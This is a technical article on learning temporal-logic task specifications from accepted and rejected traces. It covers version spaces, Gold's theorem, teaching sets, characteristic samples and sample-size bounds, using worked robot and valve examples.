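# Negative examples and counterexample traces in learning temporal-logic task specifications

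## Why successful runs alone leave loose rules standing

A temporal-logic task specification is a formula that separates a system's acceptable runs from its unacceptable ones, based on what happens and in what order. Engineers use these formulas to verify software, monitor running systems, and define success for a planner or a robot. Even specialists make mistakes when writing them by hand. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues circulated a questionnaire about one temporal logic at a research symposium. Respondents got about a third of the translations from English into formulas wrong.

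An alternative is to learn the formula from recorded runs that someone has labeled acceptable or unacceptable. An algorithm searches for a formula that agrees with the labels. Acceptable runs are usually easy to collect, since a working system produces them all the time, but unacceptable ones can be much harder to get. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of medical devices and self-driving cars, where a failed run may injure a patient or pedestrian. Successful runs alone, however many there are, can't rule out a looser rule that also allows failures, because that rule fits the same runs.

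### Traces and the temporal operators

A trace is a sequence of steps, and each step lists the basic facts (atomic propositions) that hold at that moment. Take a robot with two propositions: g, the robot has reached its goal, and w, the robot has entered wet floor. In the trace {}{w}{g} the robot starts on neither, crosses wet floor and then arrives. Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines propositions with the usual connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "implies") and with operators about later steps:

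- X g ("next"): g holds at the following step. The trace {}{g} satisfies it and {g}{} does not.
- F g ("finally"): g holds now or at some later step, as in {}{}{g}.
- G ¬w ("globally"): w is false now and at every later step, as in {}{g}{}.
- ¬w U g ("until"): g holds at some step, and w is false at every step before that one. The trace {}{g} satisfies it and {w}{g} does not.

φ U ψ is true at step i of a trace if ψ is true at some step j, at or after i, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j. F ψ abbreviates true U ψ, and G ψ abbreviates ¬F¬ψ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step. φ U ψ requires ψ to be true eventually, a condition that is easy to miss and that some respondents overlooked in the survey by Greenman and colleagues. It is also easy to miss that the formula places no condition on the rest of the trace once ψ has been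 true.

LTL was originally defined over infinite traces, which suit systems that never stop. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, store each infinite trace as a finite beginning followed by a finite loop that repeats forever. Many tasks do end, and for those LTLf interprets the same language over finite traces. The definitions barely change. X φ is false at the last step because there is no next step, and F, G and U cover only the steps up to the end of the trace.

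Some formulas change meaning considerably when traces are finite rather than infinite. Over infinite traces, G F g means that g keeps recurring forever, and F G g means that g always holds from some point on. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, show that over finite traces both mean that g holds at the last step. The choice of reading also affects what a label means. Rejecting {}{} for never reaching the goal is fair only if the run is over, because if the recording stopped early, the robot might still have reached it. The example below uses finite traces of completed runs.

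### What the learner has to find

In Neider and Gavran's formulation, the learner receives a sample consisting of a finite set of accepted traces, which satisfy the intended task, and a disjoint finite set of rejected traces, which violate it. A formula is consistent with the sample if it accepts every accepted trace and rejects every rejected one, and the learner must return a consistent formula. The version space is the set of all formulas in the searched class that are consistent with the labels so far.

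A consistent formula can still be wrong about traces outside the sample. It is overly permissive if it accepts a trace that the intended task rejects and overly restrictive if it rejects a trace that the task accepts, and it can be both.

If a sample has no rejected traces, the formula "true" is consistent with it, because "true" accepts every trace. Neider and Roy (2025) note in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* that "true" is also the smallest consistent formula, so a learner that prefers short formulas will return it, which gives no information about the task.

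Forbidding the answer "true" does not help much. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, consider an analyst who wants a specification for an algorithm that keeps two processes from using a shared resource at the same time. From a recorded run, a standard learner may return a formula requiring only that process 0 begin at its first instruction. More runs may not change the answer, because every run of the algorithm begins that way.

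### The goal and the wet floor

As a small example, suppose the intended task is F g ∧ G ¬w, which means reach the goal and never enter wet floor. Suppose also that the goal itself is dry, so g and w never hold at the same step. The learner first receives two accepted traces, {}{g} and {g}. The table shows how six candidate formulas classify these two traces and four later ones.

| Formula | {}{g} | {g} | {w}{g} | {}{} | {g}{w} | {g}{} |
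|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct label* | *accept* | *accept* | *reject* | *reject* | *reject* | *accept* |
| true | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| F g | accept | accept | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| G ¬w | accept | accept | reject | accept | reject | accept |
| ¬w U g | accept | accept | reject | reject | accept | accept |
| ¬w U G g | accept | accept | reject | reject | reject | reject |
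| F g ∧ G ¬w | accept | accept | reject | reject | reject | accept |

All six candidates fit the two successful runs. The first rejected trace is {w}{g}, in which the robot crosses wet floor on its way to the goal. The formula "true" accepts this trace, and so does F g, because the robot reaches the goal, so both are eliminated. G ¬w remains because it rejects the trace, since w holds at the first step. The two until-formulas also remain. They require the robot to be off wet floor at the first step, because g is false there, so they reject the trace too.

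The next rejected trace is {}{}, a run in which the robot stays dry and never arrives. This eliminates G ¬w, which accepts the trace. The other remaining candidates all require g at some step, so they reject it.

At this point ¬w U g still fits all four labels. If ¬w counts as one symbol, this formula has three symbols against the target's five, and no other formula of three symbols or fewer fits. (Any formula that fits must mention w to separate {}{g} from {w}{g}, and must mention g at a later step to separate {}{g} from {}{}.) A learner that returns the shortest consistent formula would therefore return the wrong rule. The formula doesn't restrict what happens after the robot reaches the goal. In the trace {g}{w}, the robot reaches the goal at once and then walks onto wet floor. The formula accepts this trace because g already holds at the first step, and only a trace of this sort, labeled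 as rejected, can rule the formula out.

A user could mean either the stricter rule or the looser one. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, test their learner in a simulated office on F f ∧ G ¬n and the looser ¬n U f as separate targets.

The remaining rival, ¬w U G g, errs in the other direction. It requires the robot to stay dry until it reaches the goal and then to remain there until the trace ends. With a dry goal, every trace that it accepts is also one that the target accepts, so no rejected trace can ever count against it. The accepted trace {g}{} removes it: the robot arrives and then leaves over dry floor, which the task allows and this formula does not. (If the goal could be wet, the formula would also accept the one-step trace {g,w}, and rejecting that trace would remove it too.)

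The choice of rejected traces matters as well as their number. The traces {}{} and {g}{w} would have been enough to eliminate all four permissive candidates in the table, so {w}{g} is redundant for those six formulas. It is not redundant for a larger class that includes F(g ∧ G ¬w), which requires the robot to reach the goal at some point and keep off wet floor from then on. That formula agrees with the other five labels, and only {w}{g} eliminates it.

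### Which labels remove which errors

The pattern in the example is general, provided the traces are labelled correctly. If a formula accepts every trace that the target accepts, no number of successes can eliminate it, and only a rejected trace can. A formula that accepts only traces the target accepts can be eliminated only by an accepted trace. If a formula wrongly accepts some traces and wrongly rejects others, either kind of trace can eliminate it.

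The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, turns this into an algorithm that tracks the version space's two boundaries, which are the most general consistent hypotheses, starting from "true", and the most specific ones, starting from "false". An accepted example makes the specific boundary more general, and a rejected example makes the general boundary more specific. In the book's example about which articles a user reads, the general boundary stays at "the user reads everything" after two articles the user read. It moves only with the third article, which the user skipped, and would never move with accepted examples alone.

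Temporal formulas behave the same way. In *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that collects waste from an office (o) and empties it into a container (c). In one accepted trace the robot visits the office before the container, and in one rejected trace it visits them in the opposite order. The formula F(o ∧ F X c), which requires the office first and the container later, separates the two. The robot also avoids a wet area (w) in the accepted trace, but a learner has no reason yet to include that in the rule. The condition G ¬w becomes necessary only after the learner receives two more rejected traces, in which the robot follows the right order but passes through the wet area.

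Roy and Huang describe a similar case with a service robot. The user wants every pickup to be followed by a delivery, with no second pickup in between. At one stage, the learner's formula requires only that some delivery follow each pickup. The user rejects the trace {pickup}{pickup}{deliver}, which rules out that formula.

With very small samples, the learned formula can instead be too strict. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a robot moves among regions A, B and a dangerous region R. The accepted trace goes from A to B and stays there, and the rejected one goes from B to R and never leaves. The formula A ∧ X G B fits both, but it requires the robot to start in A and then stay in B, when the developer only wanted it not to get stuck in R. Accepted runs with other routes would rule out this formula, but more rejected runs that end in R would not.

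### Why labels are still not enough

The six labels in the goal-and-wet-floor example eliminate the five rivals in the table, but many formulas other than the target still agree with all six. One is (g ∨ X g) ∧ G ¬w, which requires the robot to reach the goal within the first two steps and so wrongly rejects {}{}{g}. Another is F g ∧ ¬w ∧ ¬X w, which bans wet floor only in the first two steps and so wrongly accepts {g}{}{w}.

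More traces would remove these two, but another formula would always fit. If the longest trace in the sample has n steps, the learner can replace F g by "g within the first n steps", and the two formulas will agree on every trace in the sample. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) uses these bounded versions to show that no finite set of finite traces separates "eventually" from all of them. So F g has no teaching set (a finite set of labelled traces that only the target fits) in any class that contains all the bounded versions.

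There is also a cruder way to fit any sample, which Neider and Gavran describe. Take an accepted trace α and a rejected trace β. Since they differ, some formula φ(α,β) is true of α and false of β: it counts forward with X to the first step where they differ and tests a proposition there. (If one finite trace is merely the beginning of the other, the formula can test the length instead, since X true holds only when a second step exists.) Now join these formulas with "and" over all the rejected traces, and join the results with "or" over all the accepted ones:

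⋁ (α accepted) ⋀ (β rejected) φ(α,β)

Each accepted trace satisfies its own part of the disjunction. Each rejected trace β fails every part, because every part contains a φ(α,β) that is false of β. So the formula is consistent with any finite sample that does not contradict itself. For the six labels above, the construction gives

(¬w ∧ ¬g ∧ X g) ∨ (g ∧ ¬X true) ∨ (g ∧ X ¬w).

This rule classifies all six traces correctly but captures nothing about the task. It accepts {}{g}{w}, where the robot ends on wet floor, and rejects {}{}{g}, where the robot arrives safely one step later than in the examples.

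A more serious consequence of the same construction is that, when the searched class is all of LTLf, the labels alone determine nothing about traces outside the sample. Any unlabelled trace can be added to either the accepted or the rejected set, and the construction will yield a formula consistent with that choice. The version space therefore contains both formulas that accept the trace and formulas that reject it. The textbook makes the corresponding point about unrestricted Boolean functions, where generalisation needs either a restriction on the allowed hypotheses or a preference among them.

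Roy and Huang restrict the class to formulas up to a given size and limit how deeply the temporal operators nest. That leaves finitely many formulas, and so only finitely many bounded versions of "eventually". This assumes that the target lies within the limits. If it doesn't, the version space may become empty, which reveals the problem, or it may still contain a wrong formula that fits the examples.

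Neider and Gavran instead prefer shorter formulas. Their algorithm looks for a consistent formula of size one, then size two, and so on, which rules out the long disjunction whenever a shorter formula fits. Two consistent formulas can still tie. For example, if {g} is accepted and {w} is rejected, g and ¬w are both consistent and equally short (again counting ¬w as one symbol), but they disagree about {}. Preferring formulas that accept as few traces as possible also fails on its own, since Roy and colleagues observe that it leads to a model that accepts only the traces already seen.

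A person can also supply the restriction. For the algorithm with the shared resource, Zhang and colleagues let the analyst ask for a formula G φ in which φ has no temporal operators and uses the propositions cs₀ and cs₁ as much as possible. Each proposition marks that one of the two processes is in its critical section, the code that uses the resource. Their tool can then find G ¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁), which means the two processes are never in their critical sections together. But the analyst had to know roughly what kind of rule to look for.

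## Which formulas a finite set of labelled traces can identify

The classic result on learning from successes alone comes from E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit*. Gold studied languages, defined as sets of finite strings. A finite trace is a string of steps, so the traces that an LTLf formula accepts form a language.

In Gold's setting, the learner receives an endless sequence of strings from an unknown target language. The order is arbitrary and strings can repeat, but every string in the language appears at least once. After each string, the learner guesses a language. It succeeds if from some point on it always guesses the target, though it may not be able to tell when it has reached that point. To learn a class of languages, it must succeed for every language in the class and for every such sequence.

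*Language learnability in the limit for general metrics* (Alves, 2021) states the theorem that no learner can exactly identify a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language over the same alphabet. LTLf meets this condition because a formula built from X and the Boolean connectives can describe any finite set of traces exactly, and the formula "true" accepts infinitely many traces.

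Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a proof with an even weaker assumption, which is that the class contains an infinite sequence of languages, each strictly larger than the one before, and also contains their union. For the robot's goal g from the earlier example, let Bₙ be the rule "reach the goal within the first n steps". Each Bₙ₊₁ accepts everything Bₙ accepts and more, and the union of these languages is F g.

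Suppose a learner could learn all these rules. We show it traces that satisfy B₁ until it guesses B₁, as it eventually must. Those traces also satisfy B₂, so they can begin a sequence for B₂. We then show it traces that satisfy B₂ until it guesses B₂, move on to B₃, and so on. We can choose the traces so that every trace that reaches the goal appears somewhere, which makes the whole sequence a valid one for F g. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it never settles on F g.

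The proof makes no assumption about how the learner works. Johnson stresses that it covers learners that prefer simpler hypotheses and learners that abandon a broad hypothesis when an expected kind of example does not appear. So neither penalizing long formulas nor preferring specific ones can make all of LTLf learnable from accepted traces.

A preference can still work on a smaller class. Johnson reports the exact condition, which Dana Angluin found in 1980. A class is learnable from accepted examples if and only if every language in it has a finite subset that no strictly narrower language in the class contains. F g has no such subset among the rules above, because every finite collection of traces that reach the goal is contained in some Bₙ. A class with finitely many formulas always meets the condition, because the subset can include, for each strictly narrower formula, one trace that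 the target accepts and that formula rejects. In such a class, a learner that always guesses a narrowest consistent formula will end up at the target, provided that it eventually sees every trace the target accepts.

Gold's criterion is also very demanding because it requires exact success on every sequence, however odd, though it sets no deadline. Johnson argues that these conditions give it little bearing on how children learn to speak, and similar reservations apply to engineering. A formula that is nearly right may be good enough, and the runs of a working system aren't chosen to mislead a learner. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but accepted traces can still be useful.

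If the sequence instead contains every trace with its correct label, the learner can eventually find a correct formula. It can list all formulas in a fixed order and always guess the first one consistent with the labels so far. Any wrong formula listed before the target disagrees with it on some trace, so the learner rules that formula out once the trace appears. Only finitely many formulas precede the target, so the learner eventually reaches a correct formula and stops changing its guess. Gold proved that labelled sequences suffice for all primitive recursive languages, a far larger class than the one LTLf can define.

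### Teaching sets and characteristic samples

A user can supply only finitely many labels. Whether some finite set of labelled traces is enough to identify a formula depends on what the learner is allowed to do with the traces.

A teaching set for a target formula in a given class is a finite set of labelled traces that no formula in the class fits except the target and its equivalents. This definition is strict because it does not depend on how a learner chooses among consistent formulas. Any learner that returns a formula from the class consistent with a teaching set must return the target or an equivalent formula. If an inequivalent formula also fit the traces, a learner could return it and be wrong despite being consistent with the data.

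A characteristic sample for a particular learner is a finite set of labelled traces from which that learner returns the target, even if more correctly labelled traces are added. Other formulas may fit the sample, as long as the learner doesn't return them. A teaching set is therefore a characteristic sample for every consistent learner, but a characteristic sample need not be a teaching set.

Teaching sets also matter for learners that ask questions. In *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries*, Fortin, Konev and colleagues (2022) point out that membership queries alone can identify the formulas in a class only if those formulas have teaching sets. This is because the answers must rule out every formula in the class except the target by the time the learner stops asking.

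A small case from ten Cate and colleagues shows how a teaching set works. The target is p ∧ X p, "p holds now and at the next step", and the class contains the formulas that X and ∧ can build from p and q. Three traces are enough:

- {p}{p}, accepted. This eliminates every formula that mentions q or looks beyond the second step. Only p, X p and p ∧ X p remain.
- {}{p}, rejected. This eliminates X p.
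- {p}{}, rejected. This eliminates p.

If the class also allows disjunction, the three traces no longer identify p ∧ X p, because (p ∧ X p) ∨ q fits them too. Adding {q} as a negative trace would rule out that formula, but not (p ∧ X p) ∨ Xⁿ p, where Xⁿ stands for n copies of X. If n is at least the length of the longest trace in the sample, Xⁿ p is false on every trace, so this formula and p ∧ X p agree on the whole sample. Allowing disjunction therefore leaves p ∧ X p without a teaching set.

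### The operator sets that have teaching sets

ten Cate and colleagues classify the languages that result from choosing some of the operators U, F, F̂ and X, the connectives ∧, ∨ and ¬, and the constants "true" and "false". F̂ is a strict version of F that ignores the present step, so F̂ p means the same as X F p. G needs no entry of its own, since it abbreviates ¬F¬. Over finite traces, every formula of a language has a teaching set only if the language's operators all lie within one of six sets.

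| Allowed symbols | What the formulas amount to | Why finite teaching sets exist |
|---|---|---|
| F̂, X, ∧, true | Combinations of facts at later steps, such as p ∧ X(q ∧ F̂ p) | One accepted trace limits the nesting depth, which leaves finitely many rivals |
| F, ∨, true, false | Disjunctions such as p ∨ F q | The language has finitely many inequivalent formulas |
| F, ¬, true, false | p or ¬p at the first step, at some step, at every step or at the last step | The language has finitely many inequivalent formulas |
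| F, F̂, X, true | p exactly n steps from now, or at some step from then on | One accepted trace limits n |
| X, ¬ | p or ¬p exactly n steps from now, with a fixed verdict for each trace that ends sooner | A few traces of each length up to about n are enough |
| F̂, ¬ | p or ¬p at some step, or at every step, from n steps on | A few traces of about n steps are enough |

The first row covers the most expressive language, and Fortin and colleagues proved its result. If the target nests its temporal operators n deep, the accepted trace has n + 1 steps, and every proposition holds at each step. A formula in this language accepts the trace exactly when its nesting depth is at most n. Only finitely many inequivalent formulas have depth at most n, so adding one trace per remaining formula, to distinguish it from the target, completes the teaching set.

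Fortin and colleagues stated a stronger version that also allowed "false", but ten Cate and colleagues found a flaw in that part of the proof. If the target is "false", every trace is labelled "reject". The formula Xⁿ p also rejects every trace of n steps or fewer, so some formula of this form fits any finite set of these traces.

None of the six sets has both conjunction and disjunction, and the sets that contain negation have neither. The rule F g ∧ G ¬w, "reach the goal and never enter wet floor", needs F, ∧ and ¬, so it falls outside all six. An argument that ten Cate and colleagues use for a simpler target also shows that this rule has no teaching set. F, ∧ and ¬ are enough to express that g switches between true and false exactly k times. For any finite sample, there is a number k such that g doesn't switch exactly k times in any rejected trace. The formula "F g ∧ G ¬w, or g switches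 exactly k times" then agrees with every label, but it also accepts runs that cross wet floor if g switches exactly k times.

Every set that contains U also fails, given enough propositions. For example, (p U q) U (p U r) expresses (p ∨ q) U r without disjunction, requiring p or q to hold at every step until r does. Competing formulas of the form p U (q U (p U (q U … r))) limit how many times p and q can alternate before r. Any finite sample has a maximum number of alternations, so a competing formula with a higher limit fits the sample.

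The proof by ten Cate and colleagues uses the shorter target (p U q) U r. A single rejected trace, {p}{r}, rules out every rival they list for it except the simplest, so the argument needs the longer formula and three propositions. They state the classification for two or more propositions, but U alone is an exception when there are exactly two. Every formula is then equivalent to one of only four, p, q, p U q or q U p, so each has a teaching set.

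Restricting how formulas nest can make them identifiable from finitely many labelled traces where restricting the operators does not. Fortin and colleagues study chains of until-operators in which the left side of each until is a conjunction of propositions or "false". Their until is strict, meaning that it places no condition on the present step. Over a fixed finite set of propositions, every such chain has a teaching set of at most exponential size within the class of these chains. The propositions must be fixed in advance because, if the learner could introduce a new proposition c that holds nowhere in the sample, c U p would agree with X p on every trace in the sample.

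### Rivals that are too permissive and rivals that are too strict

Some formulas have no teaching set because they would need infinitely many rejected traces, and others because they would need infinitely many accepted ones. The formula F(p ∧ q), where p means that one valve is open and q that another is, requires both valves to be open at the same step at some point. The four-link chain F(p ∧ F(q ∧ F(p ∧ F q))) accepts every trace that F(p ∧ q) accepts, because F includes the present step and so a single step with both valves open satisfies all four links. No accepted trace can therefore eliminate the chain.

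The chain also accepts {p}{q}{p}{q}, where the valves open alternately and never together. Labelling that trace as rejected eliminates the four-link chain and the shorter ones. A five-link chain remains consistent, because each link needs its own step when the valves are never open together, and the trace has only four steps. In general, a rejected trace with n steps can eliminate chains of at most n links. Fortin and colleagues conclude that no finite sample separates F(p ∧ q) from all such chains, even in a language whose only operators are F and ∧.

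They also show that two small changes remove the problem. The first is to limit formulas to n symbols. Among formulas that form a single chain of X and F, it is then enough to accept {p,q} and {}{p,q} and to reject one trace that repeats {p}{q} n times. A later paper, *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Queries Mediated by an Ontology* (2023), similarly uses additional rejected examples when the limit applies to nesting depth.

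The other change is to replace F with the strict F̂. Among single chains of F̂ and X of any size, F̂(p ∧ q) has a teaching set of four traces. It accepts {}{p,q} and {}{}{p,q}, and rejects {}{p} and {}{q}. A strict chain with two links needs two steps after the first, and the accepted trace {}{p,q} has only one, so that trace rules the chain out.

Disjunction produces permissive rivals in a simpler way. The formula p requires p at the first step, while p ∨ Xⁿ p also accepts a trace if p holds exactly n steps later. Only a rejected trace that lacks p at the first step and has it n steps later can eliminate this rival. There is one such rival for every n, so some of them always remain consistent with a finite sample.

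Identifying F p fails for the opposite reason. The competing formula "p within the first n steps" is too strict, so only an accepted trace in which p first holds after step n can rule it out.

Negating both the target formula and its rival swaps the labels on the traces. G ¬w, "never enter wet floor", has the rival "stay off wet floor for the first n steps", which is too permissive. Ruling out this rival requires a rejected trace whose first violation comes after step n, so ruling out the rivals for every n requires later and later violations. Identifying F g ∧ G ¬w requires both successes and failures that occur arbitrarily late, so any finite set lacks some traces of each kind.

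### Infinite traces and schematic examples

These failures depend on every trace being finite, and ten Cate and colleagues also consider richer examples, such as infinite traces. One infinite trace can replace infinitely many finite ones. A trace in which p and q alternate forever and never hold together satisfies chains of every depth but violates F(p ∧ q), so rejecting it eliminates all the chains. Within the language of F and ∧, this rejected trace and the accepted trace {}{p,q} form a teaching set for F(p ∧ q).

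If the language also includes ∨, as in ten Cate and colleagues' example, those two traces are not enough. The formula q ∨ F(p ∧ q) also fits them, because the infinite trace starts with p. Adding a second infinite trace as a negative example, with the alternation starting with q, rules out this formula too.

With infinite traces, a single negative example also separates p from every rival of the form p ∨ Xⁿ p. The trace that lacks p at the first step and has it at every later step satisfies all these rivals, so labelling it negative rules them out. More generally, ten Cate and colleagues prove that every formula built from X, ∧, ∨, "true" and "false" has a teaching set when infinite traces are available.

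With three propositions, some formulas built from F and ∧ cannot be identified by a finite set of labelled traces, even if the traces are infinite. The formula F(p ∧ q ∧ F(r ∧ F(p ∧ q))) requires p and q together, then r, then p and q together again. Competing formulas replace the first "p and q together" with a long alternation of p and q. To rule out all of them, a single rejected trace would have to alternate p and q forever and then contain r, followed by p and q together. This is impossible because an ordinary infinite trace has no positions after an endless alternation.

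Transfinite traces are mathematical objects in which further steps can follow an infinite stretch, and no running system produces one. An example is infinitely many empty steps followed by {p}. This trace satisfies F p but violates "p within the first n steps" for every n, so labelling it positive rules out all these stricter formulas at once. With transfinite traces, every formula built from F̂, ∧, ∨, "true" and "false" has a teaching set.

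The construction depends on the language having no negation. A trace that satisfies a formula therefore still satisfies it after inserting steps anywhere after the first or making more propositions true. Each formula has a finite set of minimal satisfying traces, and every other satisfying trace extends one of them in this way. These minimal traces are the accepted examples. The rejected examples are maximal violating traces, chosen so that every finite or ordinary infinite violating trace extends to one of them. Any formula of the language that fits both groups must agree with the target on every trace.

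For a formula of size m over a fixed set of propositions, ten Cate and colleagues bound the number of accepted examples by 2^O(m) and the number of rejected ones by 2^O(m·2^m). The numbers grow because each conjunction has to allow for every way of interleaving the minimal traces of its two parts, and the rejected traces have to block all the results. The bounds apply to the examples the construction produces, and a given formula may need far fewer.

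The three-proposition formula above has twelve symbols, so m·2^m is 49,152, but six accepted and three rejected traces are enough to identify it. By contrast, Fortin and colleagues show that some formulas built from F̂ and ∧ have no teaching set of polynomial size over finite traces.

Adding either negation or X to the language makes teaching sets impossible again, even with transfinite traces. In the case of X, the target is F(p ∧ q), and each rival has the form "F(p ∧ q), or p holds at each of the first n steps and q holds right after them". If a trace satisfied the second part for two different values of n, q would hold at a step where p also holds, so the trace would satisfy the target. Each rejected trace can therefore eliminate at most one rival, however long the trace is.

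Schematic examples bring some of this power back to finite traces. A schematic example is a pattern that stands for many traces at once. Each position carries a Boolean condition, and a star means that the part before it may repeat any number of times, including zero. An accepted pattern means that every trace matching it is acceptable, and a rejected pattern means that none is. Two patterns identify F(p ∧ q) among all LTL formulas over finite traces with these propositions:

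- true\* · (p ∧ q) · true\*, accepted
- (¬p ∨ ¬q)\*, rejected

The two patterns label every finite trace, since each trace matches one or the other depending on whether p and q ever hold at the same time. Three patterns label every finite trace for F g ∧ G ¬w. Traces that match (¬w)\* · (g ∧ ¬w) · (¬w)\* are accepted, and traces that match (¬g)\* or true\* · w · true\* are rejected.

Ten Cate and colleagues turn each transfinite trace into a pattern by replacing every infinite stretch with a star. This gives them schematic teaching sets over finite traces for every formula built from F̂, ∧, ∨, "true" and "false". They believe that full LTL has no such sets in general, but do not prove this.

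They see patterns as a compromise between concrete traces and symbolic rules, but patterns are harder to label than traces. Rejecting the trace {p}{q} means judging one run, while rejecting the pattern (¬p ∨ ¬q)\* means judging infinitely many, and someone who can do that already knows most of the rule.

### Characteristic samples for every formula

Although teaching sets are rare, ten Cate and colleagues prove that every LTL formula has a characteristic sample over finite traces. The proof is based on Gold's method of listing all formulas. The teacher and the learner agree on a list, with shorter formulas first. For each earlier formula that is not equivalent to the target, the teacher picks a trace on which the two differ and gives it the target's label. The learner returns the first formula on the list that fits all the labelled traces. Adding more correctly labelled traces can't change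 its answer, because the wrong formulas ahead of the target are already ruled out and the target still fits.

The formula F g shows how this is compatible with the earlier failures. It has no teaching set, but a learner that returns the shortest consistent formula can identify it from two traces, {}{}{g} labelled positive and {}{} labelled negative. With the operators X, F, G and U, no other formula of at most two symbols fits both labels. Infinitely many longer formulas also fit, but this learner never returns them.

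The guarantee depends on the learner following the agreed order. A different consistent learner could return "reach the goal within the first three steps" from the same two traces. Following the order can also be computationally hard, since deciding whether a consistent formula exists is NP-complete for almost all standard fragments of LTL.

The samples can be large. Ten Cate and colleagues report that Gold's method needs exponentially many traces, and that a 1972 result by Barzdin and Freivalds reduces this to a polynomial number without limiting how long the traces are. Another method translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, which reads a trace one step at a time, and takes a characteristic sample for that automaton. This gives a doubly exponential upper bound on the sample's total size. Some formulas have automata that large, so this method can't do better in general, but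 a more direct one might.

A learner that tries the shortest formulas first still needs rejected traces. Its characteristic sample for F g ∧ G ¬w, for example, must include a rejected trace such as {g}{w} to rule out ¬w U g, which is shorter and looser.

If the learner tries formulas in a different order, accepted traces can replace some of the rejected traces it needs. For any learner, the characteristic samples of two inequivalent formulas must together contain a trace on which the formulas disagree. For "true" and F g, that trace is a run that never reaches the goal. It can be a rejected trace in the sample for F g or, if the learner tries F g before "true", an accepted trace in the sample for "true".

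Whatever order the learner uses, some LTLf formulas need rejected traces in their characteristic samples. If every formula had a characteristic sample of accepted traces only, the learner would eventually receive that sample in any sequence of accepted traces and settle on the target. It could then learn all of LTLf from accepted traces, which Gold's theorem rules out.

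## How many labels suffice when formula size is bounded

Gold's theorem and the lack of finite teaching sets both depend on there being infinitely many rival formulas. If the set of propositions is fixed and finite, a limit on formula size leaves only finitely many rivals, so one distinguishing trace per rival is enough to identify any formula in the class. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives two more reasons to limit formula size in a related logic: the limit guards against overfitting and guarantees that the search ends.

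The number of formulas still rises steeply with size, but the number of labels needed depends on the logarithm of that number. Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021), in *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, count the formulas that X, F, G, ∧ and ∨ can build over a two-letter alphabet. For large k, about √14 · 7^k / (2√(πk³)) of them have size k, so each extra symbol multiplies the count by nearly seven. With three propositions and a limit on nesting depth, Roy and Huang generated up to 5.1 million formulas at a size limit of 8, and 31.4 million in a single run at a limit of 9.

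### The bound for random traces

Suppose the traces are drawn independently from one probability distribution and labeled correctly, and the learner returns a formula from a finite class H that agrees with every label. A formula's error is the probability that it misclassifies a new trace from the same distribution. We want the number of traces, m, to be large enough that the returned formula has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

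Take one formula whose error is above ε. It classifies a random trace correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m traces with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such bad formulas, so the probability that any of them fits is at most |H| · e^(−εm). This is no more than δ when

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For 5.1 million formulas and ε = δ = 0.05, this gives (15.44 + 3.00)/0.05, or about 370 traces. Increasing the number of formulas to 31.4 million adds only about 36 traces. The bound holds for every learner that returns a consistent formula, whatever its search order, and does not depend on trace length.

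The size limit is an assumption too, since a user who can't write the formula is unlikely to know how long it is. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) handles this problem for automata by giving each size class a weight, with the weights summing to at most 1. For formulas, one could assign 1/(n(n + 1)) of the permitted failure probability δ to each limit n. If a learner raises the limit until it finds a consistent formula and stops at 8, it then needs ln(72)/0.05 ≈ 86 extra traces for the same guarantee.

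Learning requires far more traces when some labels are wrong. If no formula fits the whole sample, the learner can look for the one with the fewest mistakes. *Automata Cascades* (Ronca, Knorozova and De Giacomo, 2022) gives the general bound for this case, which has ε² in place of ε. With the usual constants, a class of 5.1 million formulas then requires about 15,300 traces, and the guarantee is only that the learned formula's error is within 0.05 of the lowest in the class.

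Even when few labels suffice, finding a consistent formula can take a lot of computation, because the problem is NP-complete in most fragments of LTL. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) shows that finding a smallest consistent formula is NP-complete even without negation or until, when the fragment combines X with ∧ or ∨, F with ∧, or G with ∨.

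### Low error is not equivalence

The bound limits error only on the distribution that produced the traces. If that distribution never produces a trace longer than six steps, no number of samples will distinguish F g from "reach the goal within six steps". The guarantee also no longer holds if the robot later works in a building where different runs are common.

Testing one fixed formula takes fewer traces than learning one because the bound doesn't have to account for a search through millions of candidates, so the term ln|H| disappears. Roy and Huang state that if a formula agrees with the labels of P fresh random traces, its error is at most ln(1/δ)/P with confidence 1 − δ. Sixty traces are enough for 5% error at 95% confidence. The traces must be fresh because the learner chose the formula to fit the old ones. If the formula fails the test, the learner has to start again with a new formula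 and another fresh batch.

### Rare permissive errors

The error counts wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected traces together, so when failures are rare, a formula can accept most of them and still have a low error. If 1% of runs are failures, the formula "true", which accepts every run, misclassifies only 1% of runs, well within a 5% tolerance. A sample of 370 runs would probably contain three or four failures, which would rule out "true", but a formula that rejects just those few could still accept most other failures.

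Permissive errors are therefore better analyzed separately. Suppose a formula wrongly accepts traces with total probability q. The chance that m random traces include none of them is (1 − q)^m, which is at most e^(−qm), so about ln(1/δ)/q random traces are enough to rule out the formula with confidence 1 − δ.

| Probability q of a wrongly accepted trace | Random traces to expose one fixed formula | Random traces to expose every such formula among 5.1 million |
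|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | 370 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 1,840 |
| 0.002 | 1,500 | 9,220 |

*(95% confidence, rounded)*

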